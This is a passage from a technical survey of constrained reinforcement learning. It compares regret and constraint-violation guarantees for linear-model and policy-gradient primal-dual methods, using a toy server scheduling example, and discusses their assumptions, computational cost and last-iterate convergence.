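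With blocks of √T steps, every term in the bound is of order √T except the two that come from the multiplier. Those two raise the bound to order T^(3/4), because the agent updates the multiplier only √T times and each update responds to a shortfall that may be as large as √T.

This also explains why the discounted approximation of Hong and colleagues, whose algorithm introduced the clipping, makes the multiplier unstable. That algorithm can keep a single plan for a constant fraction of the run. If λ changes only when the plan does, both H and the multiplier terms (2/κ)√(HT) are proportional to T. Changing the step size doesn't help. A step size of order 1/√T would let λ jump by up to order √T in one update, enough to cross its whole range. A step size of order 1/T would keep λ stable, but then λ²/(2η) would be of order T.

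With the fixed blocks of Yu and colleagues, H is 464 in a run of 100 million steps, and the multiplier gets about 215,000 updates.

### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues needs κ and both spans for ζ. An upper bound on the spans and a lower bound on κ are enough to preserve the guarantee, but they increase ζ and with it the regret. In the server's ζ of 14, the utility span accounts for 13.3 because it is multiplied by 2/κ = 8, so halving the assumed margin would nearly double ζ. If errors in the other direction make ζ too small, clipping can push the estimates below the best policy's true values, and the proof fails. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues needs κ and the utility spans for ρ, but not the reward span.

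Both algorithms also assume that an optimal stationary policy exists and has constant gain, which rules out the two-room problem.

Yu and colleagues don't work it out, but their proof seems to give a weaker guarantee even there. It comes from comparing the agent with a nearly optimal policy that changes rooms with probability about ε per step. This policy loses about ε per step in reward and has spans of about 1/(2ε). With ε = T^(−1/4) and blocks of √T steps, the loss εT, the block term ζT/H and the multiplier term √(HT) are all of order T^(3/4).

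Computation is a bigger problem for a very large system. Clipping requires finding the smallest value over all states at every step of every block. Yu and colleagues give the total computation as order d²SAT², which grows with the number of states even though the regret bound does not. For the ten-machine server, a single pass over 10²⁰ states at a billion states per second would take about 3,000 years.

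The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues avoids such passes by computing values only at states the agent has visited. But it recomputes these values for every step of every block, so its computation still grows with T².

| Algorithm | Model | Block length | Regret and violation | Does work grow with the number of states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first version | Table | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes |
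| Chen and colleagues, with span limits | Table | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | Yes, and it isn't efficient |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Linear | T^(1/4) | T^(3/4) | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Linear | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | Yes |

The clipped algorithm is therefore the better choice for an operator who can list the states but wants to use features to learn faster. If there are too many states to list, the usable algorithm is the one with the T^(3/4) guarantee.

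Yu and colleagues credit Hong and Tewari (2025) with removing this dependence for unconstrained problems. Hong and Tewari's algorithm takes the minimum over visited states only and controls the resulting error by keeping successive value estimates close together. This is much harder with a constraint, because each change in λ changes the reward function r + λg and therefore the value estimates.

Yu and colleagues describe achieving regret and violation of order √T in weakly communicating environments as an open problem. But Chen and colleagues reach this rate for tabular CMDPs with their span limits, and Ghosh and colleagues reach it for linear CMDPs with another algorithm, though both require solving optimisation problems for which no efficient method is known. The state-augmentation method described earlier reaches it efficiently for tabular CMDPs, so the remaining question is whether an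 efficient algorithm can do so for linear CMDPs.

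## Linear models: estimating long-run values directly

The blocks in the previous section are artificial. The agent needs the gain and the bias function, which satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation. In a linear CMDP, the best policy's q function is also a weighted sum of the d features, so an agent can try to estimate the gain and the d weights directly.

Ghosh and colleagues give two algorithms that do this, and both reduce regret and violation to order √T. One of them, called the joint search here, requires solving a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. The other, the epoch method, runs quickly but assumes that every policy explores thoroughly. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, had introduced the unconstrained version of each. (This is not the group of Wei, Liu and Ying,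 who proved the T^(5/6) bound for tables.)

### Searching for the policy, gains and weights together

The block method works backwards from the last step of a block, so it already knows the estimated values of the next states when it fits the weights for a step. A run without blocks has no last step to start from. The values of the next states depend on the same weights that the agent is trying to find, which makes the estimate a fixed point. For utility it reads

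w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(s_τ,a_τ) [ g(s_τ,a_τ) − J_g + v(s_{τ+1}) ] + e, with v(s) = Σ π(a|s) ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩

The first sum runs over all past steps τ, Λ is the data matrix from the block method, and e is an allowance for estimation error. The weights w appear on both sides, entering the right side through v.

The gain is unknown too, but the equations restrict it. For the toy server's best policy for b = 0.5, the equations with perfect data are 0.3D = 1 − J_g for a short queue and 0.3D = J_g for a long queue, where D is the difference in utility bias between the two. Only J_g = 0.5 satisfies both, with D = 1.67. If each equation may be wrong by up to 0.1, any J_g from 0.4 to 0.6 is possible.

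The joint search handles this uncertainty optimistically. It considers every combination of a policy, two gains, two weight vectors and two error allowances that satisfies the fixed-point equations for reward and utility, and picks the one with the highest J_r among those with J_g ≥ b. Each allowance must satisfy √(eᵀΛe) ≤ β, where β is of order d(2 + span). With one feature per state–action pair, the error for a pair is therefore at most β/√(1 + n) after n tries. For the server's utility, β is about 29 ignoring a logarithmic factor, so this limit falls to 0.1 only after about 86,000 tries of that pair.

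With high probability, the best policy's true gains and weights are among the combinations the search considers. The J_r it finds is then at least J_r*, and the regret is at most the sum of J_r − r(s_t,a_t). By the fixed-point equation,

J_r − r(s_t,a_t) = E[ v(s_{t+1}) ] − q(s_t,a_t) + error

On average over the policy's actions, q(s_t,a_t) equals v(s_t), so most of the v terms cancel along the run. The errors are at most of order β times the same square roots that appear in the bonuses of the block method, and these add up to about √(dT). Omitting logarithms, the result is

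Regret: span of reward bias × √(d³T)

Violation: span of utility bias × √(d³T)

The violation bound doesn't need optimism about utility because the search only accepts solutions with J_g ≥ b. Therefore b − g(s_t,a_t) is at most J_g − g(s_t,a_t), and the same argument applies.

Neither bound contains the Slater margin κ, because the algorithm has no multiplier. This is an advantage when even the safest policy barely meets the threshold.

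### When to search again

The cancellation works only while the weights stay the same. Each change can add an error of order β, so changing the weights at every step could make the bound linear in T. The algorithm therefore searches for new weights only when the determinant of Λ has doubled since the last search. With one feature per pair, the determinant is the product of 1 + n over all pairs. It doubles, for example, when one large count doubles or when four large counts each grow by 19 percent. The number of searches is at most about d log₂ T, or about 106 for d = 4 and a run of 100 million steps.

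Under a similar rule, the multiplier in the discounted approximation described earlier changed so rarely that it became unstable. The joint search includes the constraint in the problem the agent solves each time, so long intervals between searches do no harm.

### What the joint search costs

The fixed-point equation multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown weights, so the set of solutions isn't convex. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, note that the computation needed to solve the unconstrained version by brute force scales with T^d. For d = 4 and T = 100 million steps, that is 10³².

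The constraint increases the number of unknowns in the search from 2d + 1 to 5d + 2, or from 9 to 22 for d = 4. The unconstrained version always uses the greedy policy, but that policy may be infeasible under the constraint, so the policy becomes a separate unknown. Utility also needs its own weights, gain and allowance.

The policy must also vary smoothly with its parameters, for the same reason as in the block method. Ghosh and colleagues therefore search only over softmax policies, in which the probability of action a is proportional to exp⟨φ(s,a), ζ⟩ for a vector ζ of length at most L. Their theorem assumes that the best policy is in this class.

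Taken literally, this requirement excludes the toy server, because its best policy is deterministic and a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability. But a softmax policy can come very close. With L = 14, the scheduler can already choose the wrong machine less than once in a million steps, and the bound depends on L only logarithmically. A proof that allowed a small gap between the best policy and the softmax class would therefore be useful, but the published theorem requires the best policy to be in the class exactly.

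The joint search also needs to know both spans and, like the block methods, assumes an optimal stationary policy with constant gain.

### Learning from separate stretches of the run

The epoch method avoids the fixed point by measuring long-run values from what happens after each action. It keeps one policy for an epoch of B steps, then does the following:

1. It takes stretches of N steps from the epoch, leaving gaps of N steps between them, and adds up the reward and the utility in each stretch.

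2. It uses a regression to predict these totals from the features of the first state and action in each stretch. This gives the weight vectors w_r and w_g.

3. It adds w_r + λw_g to a running total W. In the next epoch, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp( α⟨φ(s,a), W⟩ ), where α is a step size.

4. It averages the utility over the epoch, leaving out the first N steps, and raises λ if the average is below b or lowers it if the average is above b. As before, λ stays between 0 and 2/κ.

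The expected total over a long enough stretch is almost exactly q(s,a) + NJ, so the agent can learn what it needs from the totals. Under the server's best policy, for example, ten steps that start with a short queue and the fastest machine yield 5.83 units of utility on average. If the server spreads the work on the first step instead, they yield 6.17. Both totals include 10 × 0.5 = 5 from the gain, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the softmax policy. The gaps make the stretches nearly independent.

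Better estimates of q lead to a better policy because of an identity that holds for any two policies π* and π:

J(π*) − J(π) = Σ ν*(s) Σ ( π*(a|s) − π(a|s) ) q(s,a)

Here ν*(s) is the long-run share of time that π* spends in state s, and q belongs to π. Always spreading has a utility gain of 0.75 and differs from the server's best policy only when the queue is short. If a server that otherwise always spreads uses the fastest machine once in that state, it loses 0.5 units of utility. The best policy has a short queue half the time, so its utility gain is 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

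The estimates from one epoch are noisy, and the method relies on W to average the noise over many epochs. Wei and colleagues contrast this with two earlier algorithms, POLITEX and AAPI, which change the policy only once their estimates are accurate. These algorithms update less often, and their regret is of order T^(3/4) and T^(2/3), respectively.

### How the epoch method reaches √T

The epoch method assumes uniform mixing, meaning that under every policy, one step shrinks the difference between any two state distributions to at most exp(−1/t_mix) times its previous size. By this definition, t_mix is 4.5 for the toy server. Each stretch has N = 8 t_mix log T steps, and each epoch has B = 32N log(dT)/σ steps, where σ measures how well every policy explores.

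In the unconstrained version, the main terms in the regret are

B log(A)/α + αTN²/σ

where A is the number of actions. The first term is large if the policy changes too slowly, and the second if it reacts too much to noise. Ignoring logarithms, N is of order t_mix and B of order t_mix/σ. The terms balance at α = 1/√(t_mix T), which gives

Regret: √(t_mix³ T)/σ

For the constrained problem, Ghosh and colleagues state the same bound, scaled by 1 + 2/κ for regret and by 2 + κ for violation. The multiplier adds a term of order (2/κ)√(BT). The block method has a similar term, (2/κ)√(HT), but its block length H must grow with T to represent the long run. An epoch only has to be long enough to estimate a policy's values, so its length B grows logarithmically and the term stays close to √T.

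The constraint also changes the proof. The agent must estimate the utility gain separately because w_g mixes the gain with q. Wei and colleagues bound only the expected regret, while the constrained result holds with high probability. Moving to a high-probability guarantee appears to weaken the bound. One term in the published proof is of order (1 + 2/κ)(N/σ)√(BT), which scales as σ^(−3/2) rather than the stated 1/σ. An argument based on the variance of the estimates would probably restore 1/σ, and the dependence on T is √T either way.

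The constants make the epochs long. With d = 4, t_mix = 4.5, σ = 0.25 and a run of 100 million steps, N is about 660 and B about 1.7 million, so the agent updates its policy and multiplier only 60 times. Ghosh and colleagues used epochs of 200 steps in their simulation.

### Two demanding assumptions

Some ergodic environments violate the uniform mixing assumption, although Ghosh and colleagues say that ergodic environments satisfy it. For example, a queue that holds up to 99 jobs and changes by at most three jobs per step can be ergodic. But an empty queue and a full one can't lead to the same state in one step, so their next-state distributions don't overlap and no finite t_mix satisfies the assumption. A weaker condition, requiring the difference between the distributions to shrink over many steps, would probably be enough for the proof. Even that would exclude the ten-machine server,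 which isn't ergodic.

The assumption about exploration is harder to satisfy. It requires a single σ > 0 such that, under every policy,

smallest eigenvalue of E[ φ(s,a) φ(s,a)ᵀ ] ≥ σ

where the expectation is a long-run average. In other words, no policy may leave any direction in feature space almost unexplored. With one feature per pair, the matrix is diagonal and its entries are the frequencies of the pairs. A deterministic policy never takes some of the actions, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any table in which the agent has a choice, including the one in the simulation.

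Using fewer features doesn't necessarily help. The toy server is also a linear CMDP with three features: a constant, whether the queue is short, and whether the server spreads the work. But if the server always uses the fastest machine, the third feature is always 0. The assumption suits problems where outside events keep changing all the features, whatever the agent does.

If the assumption fails, the algorithm can get stuck. It sets both weight vectors to zero whenever the matrix from an epoch has an eigenvalue below roughly σ/12 per stretch. W then stays the same, so the next epoch uses the same policy and will probably fail the same test. In the tabular case with σ set to 0.25, the algorithm zeroes the weights when the agent takes some state–action pair on fewer than about 2 percent of steps. The multiplier may keep rising because the policy misses the threshold, but it has no effect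 while the vector it multiplies is zero.

The bound also hides a dependence on the number of features. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the average one, which is the trace of the matrix divided by d. The trace is the average squared length of the feature vectors, and Wei and colleagues scale these to have length at most √2. Therefore

σ ≤ 2/d, or 1/σ ≥ d/2

Hong and Tewari list the unconstrained regret as d√(t_mix³T), but this is the best case, because 1/σ can be far larger than d if one feature direction rarely varies.

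Ghosh and colleagues say that one known policy that explores all directions would be enough. For the toy server, tossing a coin at every step gives each of the four pairs a frequency of 0.25. But the agent would lose reward while exploring this way. Wei and colleagues list as an open question whether the assumption can be weakened without making the regret bound much worse.

The operator must also know t_mix and σ. For unconstrained problems, Wei and colleagues remove this requirement by slowly lengthening the stretches and epochs. The regret becomes T^(1/2+c), for a small c that the operator chooses, plus a constant that grows quickly as c shrinks. The constant is a serious problem because, with c = 0.1 and t_mix = 4.5, the stretches reach the length that the proof needs only after about 10⁹⁸ steps.

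In return, the epoch method stores only a few vectors and a d × d matrix, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to T. It also doesn't need linear transition probabilities, as long as every policy's q function is linear in the features. Wei and colleagues cite a queueing network as a case where only this weaker condition holds.

### Newer results, mostly without constraints

Wei and colleagues asked whether an efficient method could achieve √T regret in linear problems without uniform mixing. Hong and Tewari showed that one can when there are no constraints. Their method has regret of order span × √(d³T), the same as the unconstrained joint search, and its computation doesn't depend on the number of states. The known lower bound, d√(span × T), is smaller by a factor of √(span × d). With a constraint, the best rate for an efficient method is still the T^(2/3) of Yu and colleagues.

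A second line of work uses linear mixture models, the class that Zhou and colleagues studied under discounting, in which

P(s′|s,a) = ⟨ψ(s′|s,a), θ⟩

for known features ψ and an unknown vector θ of d numbers. Where a linear CMDP can mix unknown distributions in known proportions, a mixture model can do the reverse. For example, an operator may have d simulators of a server's workload and know that the real server behaves like a fixed mixture of them, but not know the proportions. The agent then has to learn only d numbers to know every transition probability.

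*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret* studied such models for the average criterion in 2021, assuming the environment has a finite diameter. The diameter can be much larger than the span, so later work tried to replace it with the span. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* obtained regret of order span × d√T. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span*, Chae, Hong and colleagues (2024) reduced this to d√(span × T), which is nearly the best possible and is ten times smaller when the span is 100.

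The span condition is also weaker than the diameter condition, since a finite diameter implies a finite span (*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs*, 2021).

Constrained mixture models have apparently been studied only for agents that get resets. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) covers the episodic setting, where an adversary may choose a new reward function in each episode. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also studies the episodic setting, for a related class of models.

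Adding a multiplier to the discounted mixture methods would be difficult because they replan too rarely. Fixed blocks with clipped values look more promising, but there seems to be no published proof.

### Choosing a linear method

The table omits constants and logarithms. "Constant gain" means that some optimal stationary policy has the same gain from every state.

| Method | Constraint? | Main assumptions | Operator must know | Computation | Regret in T and d |
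|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, joint search | Yes | Constant gain, best policy is softmax | Both spans | No efficient method known | √(d³T) |
| Ghosh and colleagues, blocks | Yes | Constant gain, Slater margin | κ, utility spans | Grows with T² | (dT)^(3/4) |
| Yu and colleagues, clipped blocks | Yes | Weakly communicating, constant gain, Slater margin | κ, both spans | Grows with T² and the number of states | T^(2/3) + √(d³T) |
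| Ghosh and colleagues, epochs | Yes | Uniform mixing, every policy explores, Slater margin | κ, t_mix, σ | Roughly proportional to T | √T/σ, with 1/σ ≥ d/2 |
| Hong and Tewari | No | Constant gain | Reward span | Polynomial in T, d and the number of actions | √(d³T) |
| Chae and colleagues | No | Constant gain, linear mixture | Reward span | Efficient | d√T |

For a constrained problem with too many states to list, the epoch method is worth using only if the operator can establish a lower bound on σ that holds for every policy. Otherwise, the operator has to use the T^(3/4) block method.

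## Learning parameterised policies under discounted constraints

The linear methods need features that describe the transition probabilities, or at least every policy's q function. Nobody has such features for a robot controlled by a neural network, but a method that adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly doesn't need them. Much of the theory for this approach uses discounted constraints and bounds the number of policy updates or simulated trajectories instead of regret over a run.

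### The policy gradient

Let V_r and V_g be a policy's expected discounted reward and utility, averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. The constraint is (1 − γ)V_g ≥ b. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises a value fastest:

∇V = (1/(1 − γ)) × E[ A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

The advantage A(s,a) is the extra discounted total the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, instead of following its policy from the start. The vector ∇log π(a|s) gives the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. The expectation is over the states and actions the policy visits, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on step t. A step along the gradient therefore makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

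In the toy server with γ = 0.9, under a policy that tosses a coin at every step, the fastest machine has an advantage of 0.2 for reward and −0.196 for utility in both states. With multiplier λ, its advantage for the combined objective is 0.2 − 0.196λ, so the gradient pushes the policy towards the fastest machine when λ is below about 1.02 and towards spreading when λ is higher.

Plain gradient steps can be very slow to recover a good action that the policy has nearly ruled out. Suppose the server has one parameter θ for each queue state and uses the fastest machine with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient for that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p) times the share of time spent in the state. For the same advantage and share of time, the gradient is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5.

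### Rescaling the step

The natural policy gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[ ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ ]

which measures how strongly a small change in θ affects the action probabilities. The natural gradient is F⁻¹∇V. For the server's parameter, the entry in F is also p(1 − p) times the share of time spent in the state, so both factors cancel. What remains is the difference between the two actions' advantages, divided by 1 − γ.

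With a softmax policy that has one parameter per state–action pair, the natural gradient step multiplies each action's probability by exp( ηA(s,a)/(1 − γ) ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If η/(1 − γ) = 1 and λ = 0, one step raises the coin-tossing server's probability of using the fastest machine from 0.5 to 0.6. The epoch method in the previous section applies the same kind of rule to values estimated from a single run.

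For a network with a million parameters, F has a trillion entries, but the natural gradient can be computed by regression, without inverting F. It equals w/(1 − γ), where w is the weight vector for which wᵀ∇log π(a|s) best predicts A(s,a).

### Adding the multiplier

NPG-PD, the method of Ding and colleagues, combines this step with the usual multiplier update. It makes both changes at the same time, using the current policy and the current λ:

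new θ = θ + η₁ F⁻¹ ∇( V_r + λV_g )

new λ = λ + η₂ ( b/(1 − γ) − V_g ), clipped to the range from 0 to 2/κ

Here κ is the amount by which some policy's normalised discounted utility, (1 − γ)V_g, exceeds b.

Let K be the number of updates, which Ding and colleagues write as T. It is not the number of steps in the environment. If the algorithm can compute gradients and values exactly, and the policy is a softmax table, then after normalisation the averages over all K policies satisfy

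Reward gap ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)√K)

Violation ≤ ( 2/κ + 4κ/(1 − γ)² ) / √K

For γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.25, about 490,000 updates guarantee an average reward gap of at most 0.1, and about 1.2 million guarantee an average violation of at most 0.1. An algorithm given the transition probabilities could make these updates without taking any steps in the environment.

Neither bound depends on the number of states. The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best policy to the current one, averaged over the states the best policy visits. This divergence measures how different the two policies' action probabilities are. Each update reduces it in proportion to the gap between the best policy's combined value and the current policy's, apart from a correction that stays small when summed over all updates. A policy that starts by choosing uniformly among A actions has a divergence of at most log A.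 With ten actions that is 2.3, whether there are two states or 10²⁰, so the sum of the gaps stays small. The multiplier argument from the block method then separates reward from utility.

Ding and colleagues also analyse plain gradient steps on a table of action probabilities. Their bound for this method falls only as K^(−1/4) and grows with the numbers of states and actions. It requires an initial policy that earns at least as much reward as the best feasible one.

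### Where the approximation error enters

A table of parameters can reproduce any set of advantages, but a network with far fewer parameters usually can't, so its regression leaves an error. Part of this error is estimation error, which comes from fitting w to a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

The rest of the error, called transfer error, remains even with unlimited data. The algorithm fits w on the states the current policy visits, but the proof needs accurate predictions at the states the best policy visits. If the root-mean-square transfer error is e for both reward and utility, the bound on the normalised reward gap grows by (1 + 2/κ)e and the bound on the normalised violation grows by (2 + κ)e. With κ = 0.25 and e = 0.01, these terms are 0.09 and 0.0225, and further updates don't reduce them.

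The transfer error also accounts for failures of strong duality. In the earlier example of an agent that can't tell which of two rooms it is in, the restricted policy class had a large duality gap. Ding and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy of any kind, so they don't need to assume duality within the class. Their bound therefore holds for such a class, but the transfer error e may be so large that the bound is useless.

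### Fewer samples per update

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm must estimate each natural gradient from trajectories. Ding and colleagues solve the regression by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w slightly after each sample. With N samples per update, the error is of order 1/√N. An accuracy of ε then requires about ε⁻² samples for each of about ε⁻² updates, or about ε⁻⁴ trajectories in total.

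*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) reduces the total to order (1 − γ)⁻⁷ε⁻² environment steps, apart from logarithms and approximation error. No algorithm can improve on the exponent of ε. The method replaces ordinary gradient descent in the regression with an accelerated version with momentum, so each update to w also reflects earlier gradients. It then averages w over the second half of the regression steps.

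The saving depends on treating noise in the natural gradient estimate differently from bias, the error that remains on average. Noise partly cancels over many policy updates and enters the bound multiplied by the small step size η₁, whereas bias accumulates. Because the sampled gradients are correct on average, the average path of w is the path that accelerated descent would follow without noise. Its distance from the right answer, which is the bias, shrinks exponentially with the number of regression steps, so on the order of log(1/ε) steps are enough.

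For example, if a policy class has a ratio of squared gradient size to smallest Fisher eigenvalue of 10, the bound on the bias falls like exp(−N/400) after N regression steps. Reducing this bound tenfold takes about 920 more steps, while reducing the noise tenfold would require multiplying N by 100.

Momentum may matter less than the algorithm's name suggests. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size also follows a noise-free path on average, and for this regression its bias also shrinks exponentially. The exponential rate in the published bound is no better than that of ordinary descent, so the gain in ε seems to come from separating bias from noise.

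Both sample bounds for general policies assume that the smallest eigenvalue of F stays above a fixed positive number for every θ. The toy server's policy class violates this assumption because p(1 − p) approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Ding and colleagues note that Gaussian policies and some neural policies satisfy it, but tabular softmax policies may not.

### What ε means for a long-run average

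The ε in Mondal and Aggarwal's bound refers to discounted totals, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and not to normalised values. A normalised accuracy of ε corresponds to an accuracy of ε/(1 − γ) in the total, so the number of steps becomes

(1 − γ)⁻⁷ × ( ε/(1 − γ) )⁻² = (1 − γ)⁻⁵ ε⁻²

By the conversion lemma given earlier, normalised discounted values lie within about ε of long-run averages if 1 − γ ≈ ε/span. Substituting this gives

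(span/ε)⁵ × ε⁻² = span⁵ ε⁻⁷

For a span of 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 31 billion steps, before constants.

This figure is too pessimistic if the Slater margin per step is fixed. The (1 − γ)⁻⁷ bound holds the discounted margin constant. A discounted margin of 1 is only 1 − γ per step, or 0.02 in this example, so the problem in this calculation gets harder as γ approaches 1.

The full expression in the proof contains the inverse square of the discounted margin, which equals κ/(1 − γ). Keeping κ fixed instead gives (1 − γ)⁻⁵κ⁻²ε⁻² steps for an accuracy of ε in the total. In normalised terms, this is

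(1 − γ)⁻³ κ⁻² ε⁻² = span³ κ⁻² ε⁻⁵

With κ = 0.25, the example now needs about 200 million steps. An average loss of ε per step after ε⁻⁵ steps would correspond to regret of order T^(4/5), which is worse than the T^(3/4) of the linear block method. The conversion also needs a bound on the policy's span, which a general neural policy does not provide.

### Averages that hide oscillation

All the bounds so far apply to averages over the policies used during training. The alternating server described earlier would satisfy such a guarantee, but an operator who stopped training and deployed its latest policy would either miss the threshold or give up reward unnecessarily.

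The proof for NPG-PD shows that a single policy with the average performance exists, but constructing it requires the average visit frequency of every state–action pair, which is impractical for 10²⁰ states. Averaging the parameters θ doesn't generally produce that policy.

The oscillation comes from the form of the combined objective. The toy server's best trade-offs between long-run reward and utility lie on the line J_r = 0.8 − 0.8(J_g − 0.5). Along this line,

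J_r + λ(J_g − 0.5) = 0.8 + (λ − 0.8)(J_g − 0.5)

Write x for J_g − 0.5 and y for λ − 0.8. The policy tries to increase xy and the multiplier update tries to decrease it. If both take simple gradient steps of size η, the updates are

new x = x + ηy, new y = y − ηx

These steps circle the solution (0, 0) and slowly move away from it, because each one multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64 percent over 100 updates. Over a full circle, x is positive about as often as it is negative, so its average can be close to zero while the individual policies get worse.

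### Guarantees for the latest policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy at the end of training. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) obtains one in two ways.

Their regularised method, RPG-PD, adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on large multipliers, both scaled by τ. In the simple model above, this corresponds to shrinking x and y slightly towards the solution at every step. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the distance from the solution then falls by 78 percent over 100 updates instead of growing.

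Regularisation also moves the solution. The multiplier update becomes

new λ = (1 − ητ)λ + η × shortfall

so λ stays constant only if the shortfall equals τλ. When the constraint binds, the policy therefore settles slightly below the threshold. A smaller τ reduces this error but slows the convergence.

The published guarantee holds with τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. Each update shrinks the distance by a factor of about 1 − ητ, so convergence takes about 1/(ητ) updates, which is of order ε⁻⁶. From then on, every policy is within ε of the optimal discounted reward and within ε of satisfying the constraint. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million updates, compared with 100 for a guarantee on the average. The same rate holds for softmax policies with linear features if the squared regression errors are of order ε⁸, or 10⁻⁸ in this example.

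The second method, OPG-PD, takes two steps from the same starting point in each update. The first uses the previous gradient to predict where the policy and multiplier will go, and the second updates them using the gradient at the predicted point. In the simple model, this reduces the distance by 40 percent over 100 updates without moving the solution. OPG-PD converges exponentially fast on tabular problems, but the rate contains a factor equal to the cube of the smallest starting probability of any state, divided by the number of state–action pairs. For the ten-machine server, this factor is at most 10⁻⁸¹, so the guarantee is only useful for small tables.

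In an experiment where all methods used the same step size, NPG-PD oscillated, so its last policy violated the constraint. OPG-PD barely oscillated and reached the highest reward. RPG-PD's oscillations died out, and its reward was slightly lower, as expected from the regularisation. Both new methods met the constraint at the end.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists several methods with last-iterate guarantees, including a regularised version of Mondal and Aggarwal's accelerated algorithm. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers dual descent and primal-dual methods.

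### Policies without randomness

Even a converged policy may choose actions at random, which can be unacceptable for a physical machine. In a finite problem the randomness may be necessary, as it is for the toy server with b = 0.6.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that deterministic policies are enough if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. In such problems, the state itself can provide the randomness that a stochastic policy would add. For example, if a temperature reading contains continuous noise, a controller can base its choice on the reading's fifth decimal place. The paper also proves strong duality for these problems.

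Rozada and colleagues' method penalises large actions and large multipliers. If the q functions are concave in the action without extra regularisation, so that each has a single peak, the last policy is within ε of optimal after about ε⁻⁶ updates. The version that learns from samples needs about ε⁻¹⁸ trajectories, or about 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.1. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that the result leaves room for improvement.

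The sampled version was tested on a simulated agent that had to reach a point without moving too fast, and on controlling the speed of a fluid. In both tests, its oscillations died down and it ended up satisfying the constraint. A method that updates only the multiplier by gradient steps earned similar reward but kept oscillating, and its final policies violated the constraint.

### The data these methods need

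The sampled methods all rely on a simulator or on some other way to restart the environment. Mondal and Aggarwal's procedure for a single gradient sample shows why:

1. Draw a starting state from the chosen distribution and follow the policy, stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. Call the final state and action s and a.

2. Continue from s and a until another random stop. The total reward and utility estimate Q(s,a), the discounted value of taking a in s.

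3. Go back to s, choose a new action from the policy, and run until a third random stop. The totals estimate V(s), and subtracting them from the second step's totals estimates the advantage.

With γ = 0.99, each stretch averages about 100 steps, so a sample takes about 300 steps and two resets, one to s and one to a new starting state.

An agent in one unbroken run can't perform either reset. It could omit the third stretch, because subtracting V(s) reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The return to the starting distribution is harder to replace. If the agent begins each sample where the last one ended, it estimates discounted values from the wrong states. For example, at γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the toy server's best policy would satisfy the constraint if the samples began with a short queue but violate it if they began with a long one.

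If some state, perhaps an empty queue, recurs under every policy, the agent can use each visit to it as a restart. But visits may be far apart, and the discounted guarantee gives little or no weight to most of the time between them, even though the reward and utility from that time still count in an unbroken run.

Restarts also help with exploration. Ding and colleagues require the starting distribution to cover what the best policy will encounter, as measured in the policy's gradient directions. With a simulator, a designer can meet this condition by starting some trajectories with unusually long queues. An agent that runs without resets has to reach such states through its own actions, and any violations on the way count toward its total.

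The agent's other option is to hold the policy fixed until the starting state no longer affects which states it is likely to be in, which requires mixing. Its samples then begin in states drawn from the policy's long-run distribution. The normalised discounted utility, averaged over that distribution, equals the gain J_g for every γ, so the agent is in effect measuring the long-run average. Average-reward actor-critic methods estimate that average directly and learn a value function from the single trajectory, so the agent does not need to return to earlier states.

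## Learning parameterised policies under long-run average constraints

Bai and colleagues proved the first regret and violation bounds for general parameterised policies under a long-run average constraint, both of order T^(4/5). Their algorithm needs no simulator, but it has to wait for the agent to return to earlier states. Later methods removed that requirement and achieved bounds of order √T, mainly because they use far fewer steps for each policy update and so can correct the multiplier more often.

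### Advantages from a single trajectory

Bai and colleagues' algorithm divides the run into epochs of H steps. It keeps one policy for a whole epoch, then takes one gradient step and updates the multiplier. Computing the gradient requires the advantage of each action the agent took.

To estimate advantages in a state s, the algorithm looks through the epoch for visits to s and adds up the reward and the utility over the next N steps. It leaves gaps of N steps between these stretches, as the epoch method for linear models does. If it finds M stretches with totals y_i and first actions a_i, its estimates are

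V(s) = (1/M) Σ y_i, Q(s,a) = (1/M) Σ y_i · 1[a_i = a] / π(a|s)

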